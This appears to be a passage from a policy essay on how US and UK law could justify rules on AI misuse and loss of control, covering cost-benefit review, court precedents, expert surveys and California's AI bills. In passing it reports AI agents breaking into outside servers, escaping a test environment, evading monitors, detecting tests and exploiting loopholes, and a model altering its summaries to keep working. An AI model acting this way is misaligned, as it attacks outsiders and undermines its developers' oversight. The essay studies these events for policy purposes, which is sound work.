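A federal agency that wanted a direct trigger for deceptive models would have to choose a test and show that the rule's benefits justified its costs. Agencies usually show this by estimating the deaths or losses that a rule would prevent. Past cases make the estimate much easier, and there are some large ones for misuse but none for loss of control.

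A legislature such as Congress could enact a compute threshold without estimating its costs and benefits. But statutes often leave cut-offs and test methods to an agency, which then has to justify them.

### How an agency justifies a rule

President Clinton's 1993 Executive Order 12866 requires most federal agencies to conclude, with reasons, that a rule's benefits justify its costs, although they may describe some effects without quantifying them. If a rule is likely to affect the economy by $100 million or more in a year, the agency must send a full analysis to the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA). The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* says this duty also covers cheaper rules that would materially harm an industry, jobs or public safety. President Biden raised the threshold to $200 million in 2023. The Economic Policy Institute's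 *Rescind EO 14094 Modernizing Regulatory Review* reports that President Trump revoked Biden's order, and OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026) again uses $100 million.

Circular A-4 is the US government's manual for cost-benefit analysis. The Biden administration rewrote it in 2023, but Trump's January 2025 order, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (Federal Register, 2025), restored the 2003 version. Shapiro, in *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, says the rewrite had generally made analyses more favourable to regulation, partly by lowering the discount rate for future benefits. The 2003 version uses rates of 3% and 7%, whereas the 2023 version used 2%. At 7%, a dollar of harm 20 years from now counts as 26 cents today, compared with 67 cents at 2%, so the older manual makes it harder to justify a rule against a distant danger.

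Trump's order also requires agencies to identify ten existing rules for repeal whenever they issue a new one. It exempts rules that concern national or homeland security. An agency could probably fit a rule on AI-assisted bioweapons or cyberattacks into that exemption. The agency would need a less familiar argument for a rule about models that escape their developers' control, although the budget director can exempt other categories. Neither exemption removes the need for a cost-benefit analysis.

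Companies can't sue an agency for breaking Executive Order 12866, but they can sue under the Administrative Procedure Act if a rule is "arbitrary" or goes beyond what the statute authorises. In 2011, an appeals court struck down a Securities and Exchange Commission rule on shareholder nominations because the commission had analysed the rule's economic effects badly.

Congress can also tell an agency to use a different test. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) notes that the Clean Air Act directs the Environmental Protection Agency to set air pollution rules without weighing industry's costs against the money value of better health. In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a money value on some health benefits, saying the figures implied too much certainty. An agency could easily make the same objection to estimates of AI risk, which have less research behind them than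 the decades of work on air pollution.

### The benzene decision

The Supreme Court's best-known ruling on evidence of risk concerns benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia at high exposures. In 1978, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the permitted level in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. OSHA had little evidence of harm at or below 10 parts per million. One study had found three leukaemia deaths among 594 workers, where 0.2 would have been expected, but those workers had probably handled other suspect chemicals.

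OSHA relied on a general policy instead. If a substance caused cancer and industry could not prove that any level was safe, the agency set the limit as low as companies could manage. In *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*, Stevens (1980) rejected this approach. He held that the agency first had to show it was "at least more likely than not" that the existing limit left workers with a *significant* risk.

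An industry witness had estimated that the stricter limit would prevent at most two deaths every six years. Even at today's official value of $14.2 million per death prevented, the benefit would be less than $5 million a year, while OSHA expected running costs of about $34 million a year. OSHA rejected the estimate but offered no number of its own.

Stevens did not demand precision, calling the requirement "not a mathematical straitjacket." In his examples, a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but a reasonable person might well object to a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol fumes. He also allowed OSHA to make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. Only four justices endorsed the core of this reasoning, but OSHA has followed it since.

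OSHA's old policy closely resembles the "cannot rule out" wording in AI companies' safety frameworks. Google can restrict a model because it can't rule out a severe outcome, but an agency working under a statute like OSHA's could not impose a limit for that reason. This would hurt a misalignment rule most, because much of the case for one rests on dangers that tests can't exclude. However, Stevens pointed out that Congress has sometimes required industry to prove that a substance is safe. Congress could do the same for AI.

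The ruling also applies to only one statute. A year later, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld OSHA's limits on cotton dust and held that the agency did not have to weigh costs against benefits once it had found a significant risk. In the benzene case, Justice Powell would have required a reasonable relation between costs and benefits, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *industrial union dept afl cio v american petroleum inst*.

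### What the past cases prove

An agency writing a misuse rule could cite past attacks. Aum Shinrikyo's release of sarin in the Tokyo subway killed at least 13 people. In 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to American journalists and two senators, killing five people and making 17 ill. The FBI put the damage at more than $1 billion, much of it from decontaminating buildings. In 2017, Russian military hackers released NotPetya, malware aimed at Ukraine that spread to companies around the world. The White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion.

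These cases show that such attacks happen and give some idea of what they cost. They are much less useful for estimating how much AI adds to the risk. The FBI concluded that the anthrax came from a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory, who would have had little need for AI help, and a government carried out NotPetya. An agency would still need uplift trials to estimate AI's contribution.

For loss of control, an agency could cite the break-ins of 2026, though they caused little measured damage. It could also cite older accidents with automated systems. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market and lost the firm more than $440 million in about 45 minutes. Regulators already required such firms to have controls on automated trading, and they fined Knight because its controls were inadequate. The case is a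 useful precedent for requiring safeguards on software that might run out of control. But Knight's program had no aim of its own and did nothing to stop the staff from switching it off, so its losses are poor evidence about a model that might pursue its own aims and resist being switched off.

### Break-even analysis

When officials can't estimate how likely a harm is, they can calculate how much a rule would have to reduce that likelihood to justify its costs. The 2003 circular recommends this method, called break-even analysis, for benefits that nobody can quantify. Terrorism had made the problem urgent, and the Office of Management and Budget, which issues the circular, asked the public for advice on analysing emerging risks and homeland-security rules (OMB 2003). In 2016 the Transportation Security Administration used the method for airport body scanners.

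The formula is:

required cut in yearly probability = yearly cost of the rule ÷ harm if the event happens

To include deaths, analysts use the "value of a statistical life", which they derive from what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to lower their chance of dying by one in 100,000, they would together pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates each year, currently gives this figure. According to Houser and Sunstein (2024), the Department of Homeland Security also used the transport figures in *Best Practices for the Treatment of a Statistical Life*.

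Suppose an AI rule would cost $500 million a year.

| Harm from one event | Value | Required cut in yearly probability |
|---|---|---|
| 13 deaths, as in Tokyo | $185 million | Impossible, because one such event a year costs less than the rule |
| $1 billion in damage, roughly the anthrax letters | $1 billion | 50 percentage points |
| $10 billion in damage, roughly NotPetya | $10 billion | 5 percentage points |
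| 1,000 deaths | $14.2 billion | 3.5 percentage points |
| One million deaths | $14.2 trillion | About 1 in 28,400 |

Rules against harms of the size seen so far would have to work extremely well to justify their costs. A rule against a $1 billion attack would have to cut the probability of the attack by 50 percentage points, whereas a rule against an event that would kill a million people would need to cut its probability only very slightly.

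To break even, a rule costing $500 million a year must cut the yearly chance of a million deaths by 1 in 28,400, whatever that chance is now. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the rule has to lower it by only 3.5% of its current level. If it is 1 in 28,400, the rule has to eliminate it, and if it is 1 in 100,000, the rule could not break even by preventing that event alone.

Break-even analysis and the benzene test can also give different answers. A million deaths would be about one American in 340, so a yearly chance of 1 in 28,400 gives each person a risk of about 1 in 9.7 million a year, or 1 in 215,000 over a 45-year working life. That is far below Stevens's one in a thousand. A court that measured significance by individual risk might strike down a rule that easily passed a cost-benefit test. An AI statute would therefore need to let the agency count total deaths.

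### Extreme bioterrorism has no past cases either

A million deaths is the same figure whether the cause is an engineered pathogen or an AI system that nobody can control. Neither has ever killed a million people. Covid-19 killed more than a million Americans, which shows that a pandemic can do that much harm but not that a terrorist could start one.

The historical record is far too short to estimate the probability. Fifty years without a million-death biological attack would rule out, at 95% confidence, only a yearly chance above about 6%, which is some 1,700 times the break-even figure. Ruling out the break-even figure itself would take about 85,000 years without an attack. The record for capable AI agents is also far too short, and it provides even less evidence because they have existed for only a few years.

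Uplift trials measure a relative change in risk, so anyone doing a cost-benefit analysis still has to assume the chance of an attack without AI. Suppose everyone accepts a trial's finding that a model doubles the chance of an attack that kills a million people, and also accepts that safeguards would cancel the increase. If the chance without AI is 1 in 10,000 a year, the safeguards prevent $1.42 billion in expected harm a year, which justifies a rule that costs $500 million. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, they prevent $142 million a year, and the rule isn't justified.

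Misuse still has an advantage because analysts can extrapolate from smaller attacks. Clauset and Woodard (2013) fitted statistical curves to the sizes of terrorist attacks between 1968 and 2007 and estimated that there had been an 11 to 35% chance of at least one attack on the scale of 11 September 2001 in that period. But that attack, the largest in the data, killed about 3,000 people, so extending the curve to a million deaths assumes that the pattern continues to more than 300 times that size.

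The advantage is clearest for ordinary cybercrime. Anterola and colleagues assume it costs the world about $500 billion a year, in which case a $500 million rule would pay for itself by preventing a thousandth of the losses. The rule would actually have to prevent a larger share, because the 2003 circular focuses on effects within the United States, but an agency could check its estimate against new losses every year.

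### Planning for the worst case

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who co-wrote the Homeland Security memo and once ran OIRA, has examined what regulators should do when they can't assign probabilities. One option is to follow the maximin rule and choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. In *Maximin* (2020), he calls this a terrible idea in general, because it makes people give up a lot to avoid remote dangers. But he thinks it can make sense when the worst case is catastrophic, nobody can say how likely it is, and avoiding it doesn't cost too much.

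Loss of control and an engineered pandemic both seem to meet the first two conditions, so a legislator who accepted Sunstein's argument would have no reason to favour rules on misuse merely because people have sent anthrax letters. Whether the third condition is met depends on the rule. Requiring isolated test environments would probably meet it, while a long halt to AI development might not.

Sunstein also warns about "miracles", the unlikely but enormous benefits that a precaution might prevent. If a $500 million rule had a 1 in 28,400 yearly chance of blocking a medical advance that would have saved a million lives, the expected loss would equal the expected gain the rule needs to break even. Supporters of strict AI rules who count unlikely catastrophes must also count unlikely cures. They can fairly reply that a cure can still arrive after a delay, whereas some catastrophes are permanent,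 but it would come too late for people who die during the delay.

### Whether such probabilities belong in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor object to any use of these numbers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways to estimate the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. Forecasters can count similar past events, but none are similar enough. They can calculate the chance from a theory, as astronomers do for asteroids, but no adequate theory of AI risk exists. They can also rely on personal judgement, which nobody can check because the event is unique. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government must be able to explain its reasons to the people a policy burdens, and that a guess expressed as a percentage doesn't give it such a reason.

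In 1975, the US government's Reactor Safety Study estimated the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. There were no past accidents of that kind at commercial plants to count, so the analysts multiplied the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. Four years later, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down, and the world's record since has been considerably worse than the estimate. The study was still useful because it found that small leaks and human error mattered more than regulators had assumed. AI researchers don't yet have failure rates for the components of a catastrophe, although tests of models' dispositions could eventually provide some.

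Break-even analysis partly avoids the objection, since officials need only judge whether the probability exceeds a certain level. This helps with a $1 billion harm, because they can often tell whether a rule could plausibly halve the chance of it. But for a million deaths, the level is so low that almost any guess exceeds it, and the same reasoning would support an expensive rule against any catastrophe someone can describe. An agency would still need evidence that the danger is real and that the rule would reduce it. Experts disagree widely about the chance of losing control of AI, so an agency that picked one estimate would invite a lawsuit.

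The objection also applies to extreme bioterrorism, but less strongly, because researchers can study smaller attacks and known pathogens. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restricting AI development based on such estimates, but they favour policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk proved negligible.

### The cost of waiting for evidence

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a high standard of proof favours delay, because evidence about a new technology takes time to gather and companies hold much of it. They point to the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries, which for decades used calls for more research to put off regulation. They propose that governments first regulate to get information, by requiring developers to document risks, report incidents and give outsiders access.

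The benzene case shows the harm that waiting can cause. OSHA adopted the limit of 1 part per million again in 1987, this time with a numerical risk estimate: a working life of exposure at the old limit would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, against about 10 at the new one. Nicholson and Landrigan later estimated that exposures above the new limit during the nine-year delay would eventually cause between 30 and 490 leukaemia deaths. Even the lower figure is well above what the industry's witness had predicted for the same period.

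A defender of the Court could answer that OSHA did the calculation only because the justices required it, and that the second rule survived. But OSHA had data on workers with decades of exposure, while an agency could get comparable data on loss of control only after a disaster.

The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani et al., 2024) argues that better knowledge of AI's marginal risks should guide policy and that governments should help produce it. The remaining dispute is mainly about what governments should require until that knowledge improves.

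American law has a modest precedent for requiring monitoring before an agency can prove a significant risk. Stevens suggested that OSHA could require air monitoring and medical tests even where exposure was below its limit, to check whether the limit was right. OSHA later used that idea for cottonseed mills. According to a filing by the U.S. Department of Justice, medical experts agreed that the dust there had biological effects similar to those in cotton textile mills, but OSHA did not find enough evidence of significant risk to lower exposure. It required medical surveillance instead, and an appeals court upheld the requirement in 1987.

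A similar approach to misalignment would require developers to monitor their agents, count the runs and report serious misconduct, without setting a limit on misconduct. Such a rule could also be cheap. At $20 million a year, it would break even if it cut the yearly chance of a $1 billion loss by two percentage points, or the yearly chance of a million deaths by 1 in 710,000. However, reports don't prevent harm by themselves, so the agency would have to explain who would act on them and what they could do.

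## Expert disagreement over loss of control

An agency with no past disasters to count would have to rely partly on expert opinion. Experts give very different answers about loss of control, partly because they are answering different questions.

### The International AI Safety Report

The nearest thing to an official summary of the science is a report that governments requested at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, more than 30 countries and international organisations nominate advisers, and it does not recommend policies. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) called the likelihood of extreme control failures "highly contentious". It said expert opinion could offer some guidance where evidence was scarce but could not replace research.

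The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), published that January, defined loss of control as a hypothetical future in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Some experts considered this implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention. The worst outcome some of them took seriously was human extinction. For loss of control to occur, AI systems would need much greater abilities than they had then, and they would have to use those abilities to undermine control, whether by design or because of a technical fault.

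The second edition, from February 2026, kept much the same definition. According to a law firm's summary, Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, experts' views on how likely loss of control was still varied widely. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) judged that AI systems still lacked the abilities that loss of control would require but showed early signs of them. It had also become more common for systems to detect that they were being tested and to exploit loopholes in tests, so testers could miss dangerous capabilities.

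The same edition gives firmer evidence of misuse for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. Bengio, Clare and colleagues cited criminals and state-linked groups that had used AI tools in real attacks. For biological weapons, they reported that several companies had added safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that their models would give novices meaningful help. This concern also rests on a danger that nobody could rule out, but the companies at least knew what to test for.

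The 2026 edition devotes eight pages to loss of control and seven each to cyberattacks and to biological and chemical risks. Neglect by these scientists therefore can't explain why AI rules have focused more on misuse. In July 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also gave loss-of-control risk assessment its own heading. Researchers can agree that loss of control deserves study and still disagree about the risk.

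### A survey of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 AI risks. It used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025.

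Experts rated the severity of only those risks they said they knew about, dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy. They rated each risk once assuming that governments and companies would carry on as they were, and once assuming "pragmatic" and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

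| Risk | Experts who claimed knowledge of it | Average chance of catastrophe by 2030, no new measures | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21% | 12% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 125 | About 17% | 9% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 12% |

The gap between misuse and misalignment is small. The 95% interval for weapons and cyberattacks runs from 15.1 to 27.5%, which includes the estimate for misalignment. Experts also expected pragmatic measures to cut both risks by a little under half, which doesn't support the idea that misuse is much easier to reduce. However, Saeri and colleagues didn't specify the measures, so each expert may have imagined different ones. Experts gave the highest rating to dangerous capabilities, a category that covers harm from misuse, misalignment or accident.

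The percentages themselves are somewhat suspect. Even with pragmatic measures, the panel gave each of the 24 risks, including AI that works less well for some groups than for others, at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme events than practised forecasters do, and that worried people may be more willing to answer such surveys.

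### What the experts disagree about

The dispute is partly about what "loss of control" means. Under the definition in the International AI Safety Report, the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was not a loss of control, because it ended after two and a half days. California's lawsuit uses the term more loosely and alleges more than 80 losses of control at OpenAI alone. Huang and colleagues use it more strictly, for an AI system that durably escapes control and causes irreversible consequences. The interim report, by contrast, noted that even an irreversible loss of control over some systems need not be catastrophic.

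Saeri and colleagues' category for misalignment is broader still. Some panellists argued that AI has no goals of its own. Another replied that a coding agent that deletes a company's database while trying to finish a job is pursuing its own goal. Two people who disagree about what counts as an AI's own goal could expect the same events and still give different numbers.

Experts also disagree about whether AI systems will have the abilities that loss of control would require, though evidence from 2026 has narrowed this dispute more than the others. OpenAI's agents have escaped a test environment, and GPT-6 Astra has found previously unknown flaws in well-defended software. It is now much harder to argue than it was in 2024 that researchers have made little progress towards the kind of system that others fear. Sceptics still have a case about the most extreme scenarios, because nobody has shown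 that a model could keep operating for months while its developer tried to shut it down.

Experts can disagree more about the overall risk of losing control once they agree that AI systems are able to escape it. Suppose one expert thinks there is an 80% chance that AI systems will become able to permanently escape control, and a 5% chance that they would do so if they could. Another puts both chances at 20%. Both therefore put the overall risk at 4%. If new evidence convinces them that AI systems have the ability, the first expert's estimate rises to 5% and the second's to 20%. They now disagree by a factor of four, although neither has changed their mind about how the systems would behave.

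The 2026 incidents showed that some models will attack real outsiders without being asked, but not why, and the FTC's chairman and OpenAI gave different explanations. An agent that breaks into a server to finish a task may have no tendency to resist its developer afterward. So far, the evidence that some models would resist their developers comes mainly from simulations.

The question of timing remains almost as unsettled as before. The interim report split it into whether sufficiently capable agents would be developed in the medium term and whether methods of controlling them would be ready in time. One member of Saeri and colleagues' panel expected that by 2030 models would complete software tasks that take a person 40 to 80 hours, and considered a catastrophe quite likely if safety practice didn't change. Another expected many narrow systems to cause many smaller failures instead. The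 panel finished answering in November 2025, before any of the break-ins, so its ratings can't show whether the break-ins changed anyone's mind.

### Whether experts agree more about misuse

Saeri and colleagues report more disagreement about misalignment and dangerous capabilities than about risks with precedents, such as cybercrime. They did not formally test for consensus in the severity ratings, but their published intervals allow a rough check. If all 84 experts rated weapons and cyberattacks, the interval for that risk implies that their answers had a standard deviation of about 29 percentage points. Since the average was only 21%, this means that many experts answered close to zero and a few answered very high. The same calculation gives a standard deviation of about 27 points for dangerous capabilities, so on this evidence the experts were about as divided over misuse as over dangerous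 capabilities.

The panellists probably disagree about misuse partly because they define catastrophe differently. Several added up ordinary losses and counted $20 billion a year as a catastrophe, since that comes to $100 billion over five years. If cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, AI would need to cause only 4% of it to reach that figure. An expert who counted this way could put the chance of catastrophe close to 100%, while one who imagined a single devastating attack might say 2%.

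Results from an older survey are mixed. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, specialists and "superforecasters" (people with excellent prediction records) estimated the chance of various disasters by 2100. For human extinction caused by AI, the median estimate was 3% among specialists and 0.38% among superforecasters, about an eightfold gap. For extinction caused by engineered pathogens, the medians were 1% and 0.01%, a hundredfold gap. But for a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, the gap was somewhat larger for AI than for pathogens. The pathogen questions also covered attacks without AI, and the tournament took place before ChatGPT came out.

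Experts do share a way of breaking down misuse risk. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, examine how smaller wars might make AI more dangerous. For terrorism, they multiply the rate of attempts, the rate of success and the severity, much as Anterola and colleagues do. They give no formula for loss of control because they consider the mechanisms "too speculative" and think numbers would suggest false precision. They don't put numbers on the size of the effect for terrorism either. They judge only whether each quantity is likely to rise, and warn that the true effect could be smaller than they think or significantly larger.

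A shared formula is still useful because it helps people who disagree identify which quantity to investigate. If they disagree about the success rate, they can run a trial. Huang and colleagues attempt the same for loss of control by dividing it into motive, capability and evasion of monitoring, but other researchers have yet to adopt this division as a standard.

### Making rules before experts agree

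Bengio, Clare and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting may leave people exposed. Someone more concerned about entrenching ineffective measures could argue that a threshold for loss of control must wait until experts broadly agree on the risk, since an agency that relied on one disputed estimate would risk a lawsuit.

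Waiting is risky because a true loss of control is fully observable only once it has happened, when it may be too late to reverse, as Huang and colleagues point out. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which Bengio also co-wrote, argues that an unlikely event can be as worrying as a likely one if its consequences are bad enough. Break-even analysis can justify a cheap rule whether the estimated risk is high or fairly low, so the disagreement matters mainly for expensive rules.

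American courts have faced this problem before. In 1973, the Environmental Protection Agency ordered refiners to cut the lead in petrol in stages, to an average of half a gram per gallon by 1979. The Clean Air Act allowed the agency to restrict a fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". Scientists agreed that lead was poisonous in large amounts, but disagreed about how much harm came from car exhaust and how much from food, water and old paint. Ethyl Corporation, which made lead additives, sued and at first won.

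In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), the full appeals court in Washington reversed that result by five votes to four. Judge Skelly Wright reasoned that to endanger people means to put them at risk, so the agency did not have to wait for proof of actual harm. He would not demand step-by-step proof of cause and effect where a statute is precautionary and the science is uncertain. He also held that a smaller chance of a greater harm could count as danger. But the agency had to justify its conclusions rationally and could not act on "hunches or wild guesses".

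The decision shows that scientific disagreement does not by itself bar a threshold. The rule also helped to resolve the disagreement. Between 1976 and 1980, the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than a third, closely following the decline of lead in petrol.

*Ethyl* depended on the wording of its statute, however, and four years later, in the benzene case, the Supreme Court demanded more evidence under a different statute. In 1977, Congress moved the Clean Air Act towards Wright's view by letting the EPA act on pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" the public. Congress could use similar words in an AI statute, which would be safer than leaving courts to guess how much proof it wanted.

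The facts of *Ethyl* also resemble misuse more closely than loss of control. Nobody doubts that anthrax kills, and the dispute is over how much AI adds to the danger. Similarly, lead was known to be poisonous in the 1970s, and the dispute was over how much exhaust added to the lead in people's blood. Experts still disagree about whether the danger of losing control of AI exists at all. An agency would have a stronger case if it aimed its rule at unauthorised intrusions by AI agents, which have already happened, and treated the possibility of a permanent loss of control as a further reason to act.

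Experts agree much more about who should act than about how likely loss of control is. Saeri and colleagues' panel reached consensus that the developers of general-purpose models bear high or primary responsibility for most risks, especially those involving malicious use or the safety of AI systems. It also assigned high responsibility to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Governments have already acted despite the disagreement about likelihood. Huang and colleagues list the EU AI Act, California's SB-53 and China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 as policies that address loss of control.

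An agency that wanted to go further and set a numerical limit would lack an agreed measurement to base it on. The EPA had one in 1973, since chemists on both sides of the lead dispute could test a gallon of petrol and get the same answer for the grams of lead in it.

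## Duties of care and process rules where no measure exists

Many laws work without a measure like grams of lead per gallon of petrol. A legislature can require people to take reasonable care, or prescribe how a company must manage a danger, without setting how much danger is acceptable. The AI laws that cover loss of control mostly use one or both of these methods.

### Reasonable care and management rules

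Courts already apply a duty of care in negligence cases, and the best-known account of what it demands comes from a 1947 case about a barge. The barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its keeper was away. In *United States v. Carroll Towing*, Judge Learned Hand, who had also decided *The T.J. Hooper*, reasoned that failing to take a precaution is careless if:

B < P × L

In the formula, B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of an accident without it, and L is the loss from the accident. Suppose a developer could spend $50,000 to check that a test environment has no internet access, and skipping the check creates a 1% chance of a $20 million break-in. The expected loss is $200,000, which is more than the check costs, so skipping it is careless. Courts rarely put figures into the formula, and a jury wouldn't need them here because the check is so cheap compared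 with a break-in. The formula gives less guidance about an expensive precaution against permanent loss of control, because the answer then depends on a probability that experts dispute.

In one respect, a duty of care suits misalignment better than misuse. If a criminal uses a model in an attack, the developer can argue that the criminal's decision broke the causal link between the developer's carelessness and the harm. The developer can't make that argument when the harm comes from agents it was running itself.

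A process-based rule prescribes how a company must manage a risk and can apply before anyone gets hurt. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer described the main type in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). A management-based rule requires a company to study its own hazards, write a plan and follow it, whereas other rules prescribe a technology, such as a guard on a saw, or limit a result, such as the amount of lead in petrol. They thought management-based rules made most sense where companies differ too much for a single technology to suit them all and officials can't easily measure the result, and both conditions hold for misaligned AI.

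American meat plants have worked under such a rule since the late 1990s. Each plant must identify where contamination could occur, set a limit for each point, such as a cooking temperature, and keep records for inspectors. Some evidence suggests that planning rules work. Lori Bennear found in 2007 that factories in states with mandatory pollution-prevention planning cut their toxic releases more than factories elsewhere, with effects lasting about six years. But a factory can check whether its plan is working by weighing its waste, and a meat plant can do so by counting bacteria, while an AI developer has much less to check its plan against.

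### The British duty

Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 requires employers to protect their workers "so far as is reasonably practicable". The meaning of that phrase comes from *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who died when an unsupported underground roadway collapsed. The Court of Appeal held that an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to remove it, and may leave the risk in place only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk.

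Suppose a chemical plant will run for 25 years, with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people. The expected toll is 0.05 deaths. At roughly £2 million per death, an ordinary cost-benefit test would justify spending up to £100,000 to remove the danger. The "grossly disproportionate" test requires more. The regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, has no fixed multiplier, but if it expected a factor of ten for such a serious accident, the plant would have to spend up to £1 million.

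Most employers never do this calculation. They follow the regulator's published guidance on good practice, which inspectors usually accept as sufficient. Decades of guidance on subjects such as scaffolding and asbestos have spelled out what this vague-sounding duty requires. AI developers have no comparable guidance on preventing misaligned behaviour.

The Act also makes offences easier to prove. In *R v. Chargot* (2008), the House of Lords held that prosecutors need only show that the employer exposed someone to a risk. The employer must then prove that it did everything reasonably practicable. Under a similar rule for AI, the authorities would have to prove that a developer's agents had attacked an outsider, and the developer would have to prove that it had taken adequate precautions, but nobody would have to measure the model's disposition. In the United States, a legislature could adopt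 such a rule more safely for civil penalties than for crimes, because the Constitution limits how far criminal law can shift the burden of proof.

For the most dangerous industries, British law also requires a safety case. In 1988 an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people. The public inquiry recommended requiring operators to demonstrate that each platform was safe, and regulations followed in 1992. The regulator must accept an operator's safety case before the platform can run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the use of safety cases in AI back to safety-critical industries.

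Deaths among British employees fell from 651 in 1974 to fewer than 150 a year recently. Some of that fall came from the closure of mines and heavy factories, but the duty-of-care system hasn't failed for lack of a numerical limit.

### California's two attempts

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB-1047, written by Senator Scott Wiener. As a California Assembly committee analysis explains, it would have required developers of frontier models to create and implement comprehensive safety and security plans. They would also have had to take "reasonable care" to avoid an unreasonable risk of a model "causing or materially enabling" a critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties from CBRN weapons, as well as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something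 that would be a crime for a human. The same duty applied to misuse, which "enabling" covered, and to misalignment, which "causing" covered.

SB-1047 directed courts, in deciding what was reasonable, to consider the quality of the developer's safety plan, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with other developers' plans, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. The bill also required developers, before they began training a model, to be able to shut it down completely. This duty directly addressed loss of control. An inspector could test it by asking for a demonstration, although a successful one wouldn't prove that a model could never resist shutdown.

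Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected mainly that it covered models by size and cost rather than by use, which could give the public false confidence about smaller models. He then convened a group of experts, who recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. Newsom signed SB-53 a year after the veto. AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* describes it as a weaker sequel that put those recommendations into law. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes SB-53's loss of safety and liability provisions to technology industry lobbying.

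The California Legislature declares in the preamble to *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) that public safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but the bill's operative sections don't require due care.

The operative sections start from a definition of catastrophic risk. A developer's model must create a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things:

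- expert-level help with a CBRN weapon
- a cyberattack or serious crime by a model with no meaningful human supervision
- a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user"

This definition specifies an injury, which Google's misalignment level does not, and it uses the same injury for loss of control as for bioweapons. It also settles a question about baselines that companies have left open. A risk doesn't count if the model's information is already public in much the same form from a source other than an AI model, so a developer can't excuse its model's weapons advice by showing that a competitor's model gives the same advice.

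A developer with more than $500 million in revenue must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the developer's approach to thresholds for dangerous capabilities, to safeguards and to outside assessment. It must also cover risks from using models internally, including the risk that a model will circumvent oversight. The developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its internal-use assessments, normally every three months. The developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, and only the Attorney General can sue for it.

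### Reporting deception

SB-53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Loss of control counts as an incident if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception counts even if no one is injured, when a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

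This clause comes closest to a threshold for a disposition. It avoids the problem of clean test records because it depends on one real event. It also excludes acts that testers asked for, such as GPT-6 Astra's evasion of monitors. But every element is open to argument. For example, when an unreleased OpenAI model altered the summaries it used to continue its own work, it was debatable whether the model was deceiving OpenAI and whether the risk of a catastrophe materially increased. The developer answers these questions first, and if it answers no, the state may never hear of the event.

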